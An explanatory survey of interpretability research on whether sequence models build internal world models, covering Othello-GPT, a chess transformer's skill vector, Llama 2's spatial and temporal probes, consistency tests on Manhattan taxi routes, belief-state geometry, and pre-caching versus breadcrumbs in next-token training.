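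Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing its activations. Suppose a row contains a black disc, then a white disc, then an empty square, and it is Black's turn. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the white disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and would be illegal unless it trapped a disc along another line. The researchers kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original colour from activations at earlier moves.

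They scored the result by comparing the network's N most probable moves with the N moves that were legal on the edited board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the network made about six wrong moves in every 100 positions. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, which a table of familiar positions would not contain. Errors on those boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

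### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of linear probes was odd, because many other properties of text correspond to simple directions in a model's activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe trained with those labels classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

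The choice matters because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. If "mine" is +1 and "yours" is −1, and Black's turn is +1 and White's is −1, a disc is black when the product of the two numbers is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives the right colour in all four cases, so the first linear probes could not recover the colour even though the information was there.

| Probe | Lowest error, trained network | Lowest error, random network |
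|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| One hidden layer, black/white/empty (Li and colleagues) | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty (Nanda and colleagues) | 0.4% | 63.0% |

The last baseline is too easy to beat. Nanda and colleagues got an error rate of 38.2% without any network, by always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game. But an error rate of 0.4% is far below all of these baselines.

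The new directions also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, slightly fewer than the original method, and a similar edit that removed a disc left 0.02. The simpler edits are also somewhat better evidence that the network uses the board. The earlier method searched for a change that would produce the desired probe output, and such a search can find pathways that a network doesn't normally use. In the new method, the direction came from the board labels, and the researchers chose only how far to push along it.

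However, the network does not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be using a shortcut, such as checking whether an empty square has enemy discs around it. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per position. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, like the mixture of procedures and shortcuts that Beckmann and Queloz describe in larger models.

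The basic finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The finding still needs explaining, because the probes recover even the state of squares that have no bearing on the next move.

### A chess model that estimates the players' strength

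Othello-GPT's clearest results came from random games, and the same editing techniques had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained transformers with 25 million and 50 million parameters, one character at a time, on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess.

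The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 games, every game had reached a sequence of moves absent from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not reciting games. A linear probe identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a random network.

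Karvonen then deleted a piece that the model was about to move from its activations, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. Without the edit, about 41% of the model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, typically because it tried to move that piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit also blurred the model's record of nearby pawns.

Human games, unlike random ones, reflect differences in skill. Strong and weak players often make different moves in the same position, so a model can predict moves better if it can estimate the player's skill. A probe could distinguish players with Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength, below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on a random network.

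Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "skill vector". Adding it to the activations in ordinary games raised the larger model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the rate to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector helped much more, raising the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

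This last result is evidence of a hidden capability as well as of internal structure. A single fixed vector can't contain much chess knowledge, so the model must already have been able to play these positions better than it did. It was trained to predict what people would play, and playing well helps with that only when the players are good. Karvonen suggests that the random moves resembled those of weak players, so the model predicted the moves a weak player would make next.

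### Places and dates in Llama 2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for similar world models in general language models, which learn about much more than chess. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama 2, an open family of models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. They also trained probes to predict dates, such as the years in which historical figures died.

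R², the standard score for such predictions, is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for places around the world, on names the probe had not seen in training. It scored 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for the death dates of historical figures and only 0.36 for places within New York City. More complex probes did little better, and smaller models did worse.

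A probe could score 0.91 even if the model had no map. Suppose that the model represents only which country each place is in. The probe can learn from its training labels where each country lies, and then put every French town in the middle of France. If the centres of countries vary in latitude with a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and places vary around those centres with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the variances are 625 and 25, and the probe would score 625/650, or 0.96.

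Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this problem by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to the target's true location than the target's own predicted location was. Chance would give 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the target's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right place. When they left out one New York borough at a time, the error rose to 0.433, which is close to chance.

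So the model has more than a list of countries, but it might have only a list of regions. The places people mention together in text also reveal a good deal about geography. Earlier researchers had used such word statistics to recover rough coordinates for a few hundred cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark say that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the coordinates. They have some evidence of use for dates. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a single neuron whose activity tracked when songs, films and books came out, and fixing it at different values changed the decade the model predicted. That shows an effect on one kind of answer, whereas someone with a map can work out which of two towns is nearer, or what lies between them, without having read about it. Gurnee and Tegmark call what they found "basic ingredients" and only conjecture that it belongs to a fuller world model.

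### Accurate next steps from an inaccurate map

The studies so far look for a state inside the network. Another approach ignores the activations and tests whether the model's predictions are consistent with a single world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used worlds with a fixed number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street grid. They proved that a model has recovered such a world if and only if it is always right about which next steps are possible. But a model that is nearly always right about those steps can still be badly wrong about the world.

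For example, suppose a street has 100 junctions, numbered from west to east, and a car can go East or West from every junction, except that it can't go West from 1 or East from 100. A model ignores the journey so far and always gives each direction a probability of one half. It treats all 200 combinations of junction and direction as possible, and 198 of them are, so it is right about 99% of them. Yet it doesn't track where the car is, and its predictions allow the car to continue past either end of the street.

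Checking single steps will rarely expose the mistake. Both directions are open at junctions 50 and 97, so even a correct model would give the same next steps at both. But a car can go East four times from 50 and not from 97. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory, implies that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is allowed from one but not the other, though it may be much longer than one step.

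Vafa and colleagues built two tests from this idea:

- Sequence distinction takes two histories that end in different states and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are possible from one but not the other. The model above fails this test for every pair of junctions.
- Sequence compression takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The model above passes, because it allows everything after every history.

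A model that counts moves East but doesn't subtract moves West could fail the compression test. A car that starts at junction 1 and goes East and back 99 times is still at junction 1, but the model's count has reached 100, so it rules out going East. The model would never make a mistake on short trips in the middle of the street. In practice, a trained network gives every token some probability, so the researchers count a step as accepted when its probability exceeds a threshold.

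### Manhattan from taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions through Manhattan. They generated turn-by-turn routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One training set used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third used random walks.

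The models did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was possible, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also appeared to encode the car's current location. But the models did badly on the compression and distinction tests.

The researchers reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied to show what was wrong. The maps looked little like Manhattan. Some streets had physically impossible orientations, and others would have to pass over the streets between their ends like flyovers. A model can produce such a street if it loses track of the car's position and then gives a turn that would be possible somewhere else.

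The errors also affected route planning, which broke down when the researchers introduced detours. A driver with an accurate map can find a new route after a detour, but a model that has learned only which turns tend to follow which others may have no basis for choosing the next turn after an unusual one.

Training on shortest routes may have given the models little chance to learn about wrong turns, which could partly explain the detour results. But Vafa and colleagues report that the reconstructed map was poor for every model, even after training on random walks, which were full of odd turns. They also found this kind of incoherence in Othello and in logic puzzles. The taxi result is a particular problem for arguments that rely on probes, because researchers could apparently read the location from the activations of a model with no coherent map.

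### Orbits without gravity

A model might also predict one thing well but fail to use what it has learned for anything else. For comparison, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that don't involve planets.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on the coordinates of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately, even in systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples of the force on a planet at points along its orbit. Under Newton's law of gravitation, this force is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned something like Newton's mechanics, a few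 examples should have been enough for it to predict the force correctly.

The fine-tuned model predicted forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted these predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the data they used. This is surprising because the model's predictions of position were consistent with gravity, and accurate positions contain most of the information needed to calculate force. If a planet moves 10 units in one interval and the model correctly predicts that it will move 8 in the next, the difference of −2 gives its acceleration, and force is mass times acceleration.

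The same team ran a more general version of the test, which they call an inductive bias probe, on worlds with a limited number of states. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled examples, look at its guesses for the rest, and repeat this with new labels. For two inputs x and x′, and the model's guesses m(x) and m(x′), they measure:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same state)

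D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different states)

A model that gave every input the same label would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so a model has to do well on both. On Othello, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the board itself, so two different boards with the same legal moves would tend to get the same label.

This is consistent with the editing experiments, because Othello-GPT can keep a board in its activations and use it to choose moves even if a small amount of fine-tuning relies on something closer to the output, such as the list of legal moves. But it does limit what the board can be used for. Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better scores on their probe did better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depended on the state.

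If fine-tuning can't bring out Newton's law, whether the model "has" it is partly a matter of definition, and a different fine-tuning method might succeed. Scale alone did not fix the problem. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the force failed to emerge even in a model of GPT-2's size trained on 20 billion tokens, and starts from that unexplained failure.

### Facts that follow from other facts

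Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, look for the cause in how such models are trained. They built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which every action is possible in every state. Each world obeys a rule. In one, moving left and then right always returns to the starting state. In another, the order of two actions makes no difference. They trained models on 95% of the transitions and tested them on the other 5%, all of which could be inferred from the rule and the training data. In the first world, for example, a model that has seen that going left from state 2 leads to state 1 should be able to infer that going right from state 1 leads to state 2.

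They compared two ways of training on the same paths. Suppose a path goes from state 0 to 1 to 2 by moving right twice. In next-state training, the model sees "0, right, 1, right" and has to predict 2. In compositional training, it sees only "0, right, right", so it has to work out the middle state itself.

Models trained to predict the next state learned every transition in their training data but did no better than chance on the missing ones, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. The result was the same for transformers, recurrent networks and a state-space model. Wider networks, larger worlds and longer training did not help, and accuracy on the missing transitions in the left–right world stayed below 1%. Models given compositional training averaged 96% accuracy across three kinds of rule, but they never learned that repeating an action a fixed number of times returns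 to the start.

One explanation is that a model which is always given the current state can store each transition as a separate fact. When the middle state is missing, the model has to produce an internal version of it and start the next move from there, which connects the facts.

Even then, the models were less accurate when one inference depended on others. A transformer trained on two-step paths got 95% of missing transitions right when they followed directly from the training data. Accuracy fell to 49% when the transformer first had to infer another missing transition, and to 15% when it needed two such intermediate rounds. Training on four-step paths raised accuracy with one intermediate round to 95%, but accuracy still dropped for longer chains of inference.

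Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned pretrained language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata. One version of the text named every person in the chain, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included the single-step facts. The researchers then asked the models for relations the text had never stated, such as who Dana's grandparent was.

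With the first wording, the models inferred about 1% of the missing facts. With the second, they inferred 73% of the grandparents and 45% of the facts where one relation exactly reverses another, such as predecessor and successor. With either wording, they failed to infer children from parents, apparently because a parent can have several children. In an artificial family tree, a 10% chance of a second child reduced accuracy from 99% to 63%.

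The 73% is somewhat inflated, because "parent's parent" nearly states the answer. In an artificial world, removing such hints reduced accuracy from 92% to 50%, while accuracy with next-state training stayed at zero. The models are also small by 2026 standards, and they had to answer from memory, without the relevant facts in the prompt. A chatbot that can write out its reasoning might recall that Ines is Dana's parent and that Vera is Ines's parent, then work out the answer from those two facts.

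The results still help explain the earlier studies. A record of an Othello game lists moves but never shows the board, so Othello-GPT had to compute the board, as in compositional training. The orbit model was given every position and could predict each one from the previous one. The taxi models fit this pattern less well, because their data also left out the intersections and their maps were still wrong. Hiding the state seems to help a model learn to represent it, but isn't enough to ensure that the representation is correct.

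### What "has a world model" may mean

People use the term "world model" for very different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. That would include systems trained on video and very probably Llama 2's coordinates. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that every language model is by definition a world model, whose state is the text so far and whose only action is to add a token. But the next state is then just the current text plus the added token, so a model that had learned nothing would also qualify.

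Three narrower meanings of "world model" are more useful because an experiment can show that a model fails them. The first is that the state of the world is decodable, meaning a probe can read it from the model's activations far better than from a random network's. The second is that the model causally uses the state, so editing the state inside the model changes the output to match. The third is that the model's predictions are globally consistent, meaning they agree with a single world whatever sequence of inputs led to a given state.

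Othello-GPT and the chess model clearly meet the first two standards. Researchers can decode the coordinates of places from Llama 2, but the clearest evidence that the model uses such information concerns dates. The taxi models show why the third standard needs its own test, since they apparently encoded the car's location without having a consistent map. A consistent model could also fail the first standard if researchers probed for the wrong property, as they did when they looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.

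Dubois cites the Othello, chess and Llama 2 results as proof that language models contain world models, and Vafa and colleagues cite their maps as evidence that these world models are less coherent than they look. Both can be right, because the first claim is about what the activations contain and the second is about whether the predictions are consistent with one another. Global consistency also comes in degrees: a map of Manhattan with one missing street is inexact, but a taxi driver might use it for years without noticing. How far today's largest language models fall short of global consistency is still unclear, because these tests used networks trained on narrow tasks and language models of at most 4 billion parameters.

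## Why predicting the next token teaches more than the next token needs

Othello-GPT represents discs that have no bearing on the next legal move. This is odd because it was trained only to predict that move, and it could do so just as well without representing those discs. They may matter ten moves later, so perhaps a good predictor of whole games has to represent them. But training corrects the network only for its errors on next tokens, so we still need to explain how information for later tokens gets into its activations.

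### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose someone records each day in a diary as "wet" or "dry". The weather is always either settled or unsettled, but they don't record which. A settled day is wet with probability 0.2 and an unsettled day with probability 0.6, and each night the weather stays in the same state with probability 0.9. This is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces a visible token at each step.

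A reader who knows these rules but has seen no entries should give each state a probability of 0.5. The probability that the first entry is "wet" is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. If it is "wet", the probability that the first day was settled falls to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. The weather may change overnight, so the probability that the second day is settled is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. The reader should therefore expect "wet" again with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48.

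The pair of probabilities (0.30, 0.70) is the reader's belief state. In general, after a token x, a belief η becomes:

η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1)

Here T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. Multiplying ηT(x) by 1, a column of ones, adds up its entries. For the first "wet" entry, ηT(x) is (0.12, 0.28), and dividing by the sum, 0.40, gives (0.30, 0.70). The belief state contains everything in the past entries that helps predict future ones, so no predictor can do better than one that uses it.

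In this example, the next-token probabilities contain just as much information, because a 0.48 chance of "wet" can only mean a 0.30 chance of settled weather. With three hidden states, this is no longer guaranteed. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit.

Suppose a reader joins this sequence at an unknown point and sees "01". The random bit must come next, so the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the reader sees "10" instead, the next token is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, again with equal probability. But the token after that is certain to be 0 if the reader saw "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time if the reader saw "10".

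A recurrent network reads text once and carries a summary forward. The next-token probabilities are the same after "01" and "10", so a summary containing only those probabilities would not distinguish the two, and the network would predict badly one step later. A known theorem implies that the best possible recurrent predictor must keep every distinction that affects any later token. A transformer can attend to the earlier tokens again, so it could in principle discard the distinction and recompute it when needed. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implication for transformers is much less obvious, so experiments are needed to test it.

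### Belief states in trained transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, so that they could calculate the correct belief about the hidden state after every sequence. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden states. Beliefs about them can be plotted as points in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state, and these points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled across sequences, it put all the points near the centre of the triangle.

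In Mess3, however, as in the diary, the next-token probabilities determine the belief. The better test used a process that produces two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. If the transformer represented only those probabilities, the distances between its representations should have matched the distances between the probabilities. They matched the distances between beliefs much better (R² = 0.95) than the distances between probabilities (R² = 0.31).

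The researchers found this geometry only when they combined the activations from all the layers. That makes sense, because the last layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities and can discard everything else. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So good prediction doesn't require this geometry, even though ordinary training produced it.

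The 2024 study did not identify a circuit that updates the beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues proposed and tested a way for attention to carry out a constrained version of the update (*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, 2025).

The belief state for a board game or for English would have far more dimensions than the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer to this problem. The researchers ran five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, and merged their outputs into a single token. A joint belief about all five needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need two each, or 10 in total. The trained transformers used about 10. When the researchers linked the processes, so that separate beliefs lost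 some information, the transformers still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later in training. A language model might likewise keep many small beliefs, such as who is speaking and which tense the story is in, instead of one joint belief.

The evidence from full-sized language models is newer. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of the letters F, Q and V generated by hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. After 15,000 tokens, linear probes could recover beliefs about the hidden state, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and the process. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered these beliefs more accurately than is possible from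 the correct next-token probabilities alone.

When Balcells and colleagues edited the activations to represent a different belief, the models' predictions shifted to match it, but they did not when a random belief was inserted. A belief includes the next-token probabilities, though, and these alone could explain the shift. The experiments do not show whether the other information in the belief affects the models' later predictions. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well.

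They also found a small sign of hidden capability. For most combinations of model and process, a simple decoder trained on intermediate activations predicted the next token better than the model's own output did, so the model had information that its final layers did not fully use.

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers have to search it for belief-like shapes without knowing the right answer. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked in Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose combined activity forms a triangle or a similar figure. Levinson found 13 candidates. In five, the position within the figure predicted the next token better than any single feature could, for at least some inputs.

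Only one of those five also did well under steering. It seemed to distinguish first, second and third person, and scored 0.419, against at most 0.358 for groups of random features. Even this group passed the prediction test only near the corners of the triangle and failed in the middle, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson calls his findings preliminary, and they are much weaker than the evidence from artificial sequences.

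### Three parts of the training signal

The theory describes an ideal predictor, but a real network develops its features through many small changes to its weights. Each training step calculates the gradient, which measures how slightly changing each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) split this gradient into parts to find out which ones produce features that aren't needed to predict the next token.

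They choose one activation, the residual stream at position i after some layer. Let Lⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Let Lⱼ* be the same loss, calculated so that the gradient treats the chosen activation as a constant and no training signal passes through it. Then:

Direct learning = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

Pre-caching = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over every j except i

Circuit sharing = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over every j

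The first two formulas subtract the blocked gradients and the third adds them back, so the three parts sum exactly to the whole gradient.

In "The keys to the cabinet are", the token after "keys" is "to", so direct learning encourages whatever information at "keys" helps to predict "to". The plural matters three tokens later, at "cabinet", where the model has to predict "are". Pre-caching occurs when an error in that later prediction trains the model, through attention from "cabinet" to "keys", to record the plural at "keys".

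Circuit sharing covers every training signal that reaches the weights without passing through the chosen activation. If the same text later contains "the doors are", the model needs the information that "doors" is plural right away, to predict "are". A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so weights that learn to record the plural at "doors" tend to record it at "keys" too. Only direct learning concerns an activation's own next token, so a next-token loss doesn't train each activation solely to predict that token.

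### Training without pre-caching

Researchers can test how much the indirect signals matter by blocking them. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced myopic training, in which later positions can still read earlier activations but no training signal from their errors passes back through those activations. This removes pre-caching. To reduce circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues used one set of weights for early positions and another for later ones.

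The researchers first tried both methods on toy tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In the Majority task, ten random tokens are followed by ten tokens drawn from whichever was most common among the random ones. Two-layer transformers recorded the most common token so far even during the random part, where knowing it doesn't help predict the next token. Probes read it less well when the researchers blocked pre-caching or circuit sharing, and worst when they blocked both.

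In the second task, Conditioned Majority, the last ten tokens depend on which token most often followed "A". The natural solution is for one layer to mark each position where the previous token was "A", and for the next layer to count the tokens at the marked positions. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, so myopic training doesn't teach the first layer to make them. Ordinary models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, compared with 76% for myopic models. Pre-caching may therefore be necessary whenever one layer computes something that another layer uses at a later position, even if the computation is much simpler than planning a sentence.

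Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, which means that the typical probability the model gave to the correct token fell from about 8% to under 4%. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well on the myopic models, so the models could learn simple syntax without pre-caching. Pre-caching did help produce a feature that tracked how far through the story a passage came, although the model saw only 64 tokens at a time.

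### Why Othello-GPT's board is fragile

For the Othello board, the researchers measured how much each part of the gradient contributed to the network's record of each square. They trained a network and fitted a probe to find the direction w that represents a square. They then repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same games in the same order. At each step they calculated how much each part of the update reduced the mismatch:

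R = ½(w · r − w · r_final)²

Here r is the activation at that point in training and r_final is the activation in the finished network. Adding up these reductions over the whole run gives each part's influence. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as needed if changing the disc's colour would change which moves were legal next. Their 95% confidence intervals for the average influence were:

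| Part of the gradient | Needed squares | Unneeded squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning had no detectable influence on the unneeded squares, as expected, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both had a positive influence. Circuit sharing probably had the larger influence. A disc that is irrelevant on one turn may determine which moves are legal on another, and the same weights must compute its colour on both.

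This also explains why Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board can be real but fragile. The network records the unneeded squares, but with about half the total influence behind them. Probes read them less accurately than the needed squares in every layer, and the gap widened with depth. That would help explain why the fine-tuned Othello models that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

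The evidence comes from a single training run of a six-layer network and covers only the 16 central squares and every fourth move. The influences also varied a lot between points in the game, so the sizes in the table are less certain than the general pattern.

### Preparation or breadcrumbs

Researchers can often predict tokens beyond the next one from a language model's activations at the current position. Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. Under pre-caching, the model computes features because they will be useful later, even if they don't help now. Under the "breadcrumbs" explanation, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and some of this also helps with later tokens. For example, recognising that a text is a recipe helps a model predict both the next word and the word five places later.

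The first experiment used a task in which computing values in advance helps. At each position the model received a number x and a switch. It had to return x if the switch was off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it was on. A small transformer can hardly compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each one when the number arrives. With the switch on 30% of the time, a two-layer transformer trained the ordinary way had an error of 0.003, compared with 1.03 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

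The transformer prepared the sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, about 90% of the sines are never used, since 0.99¹⁰ is 0.90. So transformers can learn to prepare for events that rarely happen.

The result was different on ordinary text, where a GPT-2-sized model had a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use no information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although its training did not reward preparing information for later positions. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of the look-ahead in small language models. The difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in tests of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

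That trend is hard to reconcile with the TinyStories result, where much smaller models had a gap of 0.76 instead of 0.12. The two studies used different text and amounts of training, and some of the larger gap may arise because tiny models learn poorly when researchers remove part of their training signal. We can't tell from either number how much preparation takes place in a current frontier model.

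Rofin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They could not repeat its training, so they estimated the balance between pre-caching and direct learning from the finished model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at a time, at a token where it was strongly active, and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

Q = total change in predictions of later tokens / change in the prediction of the next token

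A high Q means that a feature mostly affects later tokens. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were unusually common among those with the highest and lowest Q. One feature for class and method definitions in code had a Q of about 13,700, while one for HTML and style sheets had a Q of 0.002. The high values may occur because many elements of code, such as an opening bracket, constrain the text long after they appear.

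The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from a single activation, and checked which features the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps tended to rely less on features with a higher Q. If preparation were responsible for look-ahead, they should have relied on those features most. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because the features that reveal future tokens tend to be the ones the model uses for the next token.

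This seems right as an account of average look-ahead, but it doesn't settle why the features formed. Q only describes models close to the finished one, so if a feature first formed through pre-caching and later became useful for the next token, its Q would no longer show that. A linear map may also miss preparation that affects later tokens only in combination with the tokens in between. And an average over thousands of features doesn't rule out planning in particular cases, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it.

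### Coordinates that come cheaply

A model can also learn more than the next token requires because a simple computation provides the extra information. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies transformers trained on random walks across a grid. Each walker starts at the origin and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In one version it must return to the origin at the end, in another it must finish at one of two points, and in a third it must also avoid obstacles. In every version, the walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk, but predicting the next step often requires less information.

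For example, the obstacles let a walker at (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0) go only up or down, with equal probability. The next-step probabilities are the same at all three positions, but the walks differ later because only (0, 0) is the finishing point. The transformers' activations still distinguished the positions.

The researchers traced this to the first attention layer, which represents each move as a vector for its direction and averages these vectors with roughly equal weight. After right, right, up and left, the average move is (¼, ¼), which is the walker's position (1, 1) divided by the four steps. The same layer also encodes roughly the logarithm of the number of steps. These coordinates accounted for 86% to 99% of the variance in the activations after attention, and they were almost the same in well-trained networks for all three versions. The MLP then turned them into next-step probabilities,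 which differed between versions.

Pre-caching cannot explain all of this. Some of the transformers had only one layer, so no later position could read the activations that came after attention. Those activations still recorded the time when the walker was back at the origin, even though the next-step probabilities there are the same at different times. Circuit sharing is the more likely source, because the network needs the time at other points on the grid and the same averaging supplies it everywhere.

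Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted the next step just as well. Probes could also read the walker's position from them, but it was mixed with other information and did not form a separate stage of the computation. Representing the position as a tidy set of coordinates therefore depended on attention.

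## Arithmetic, fact chains and planning inside a single forward pass

The transformers trained on grid walks found a walker's position by averaging its moves, which works for any walk. A network could also get many answers right by storing a large set of rules that each cover a few cases. Arithmetic is useful for telling these approaches apart because it has exact methods, and researchers can check whether a model uses one of them.

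### From memorised sums to rotations

The clearest example of a network learning a general rule is still the one that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. Its accuracy on unseen sums jumped late in training, which researchers call "grokking". The network adds by using rotations, a method that is easier to follow with a modulus of 7.

If the numbers 0 to 6 are equally spaced around a circle, each is 51.4° further round than the last, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Adding these angles gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

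The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't add the angles directly. It multiplies instead, using a standard identity:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

A similar identity gives the sine. The embeddings supply the cosines and sines of the two numbers, and the attention and MLP layers compute the products. The network then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to:

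cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wrap around the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder. The network adds up the scores for several values of k. The table shows why this helps, using 5 + 4 modulo 7 as an example.

| Possible answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
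|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
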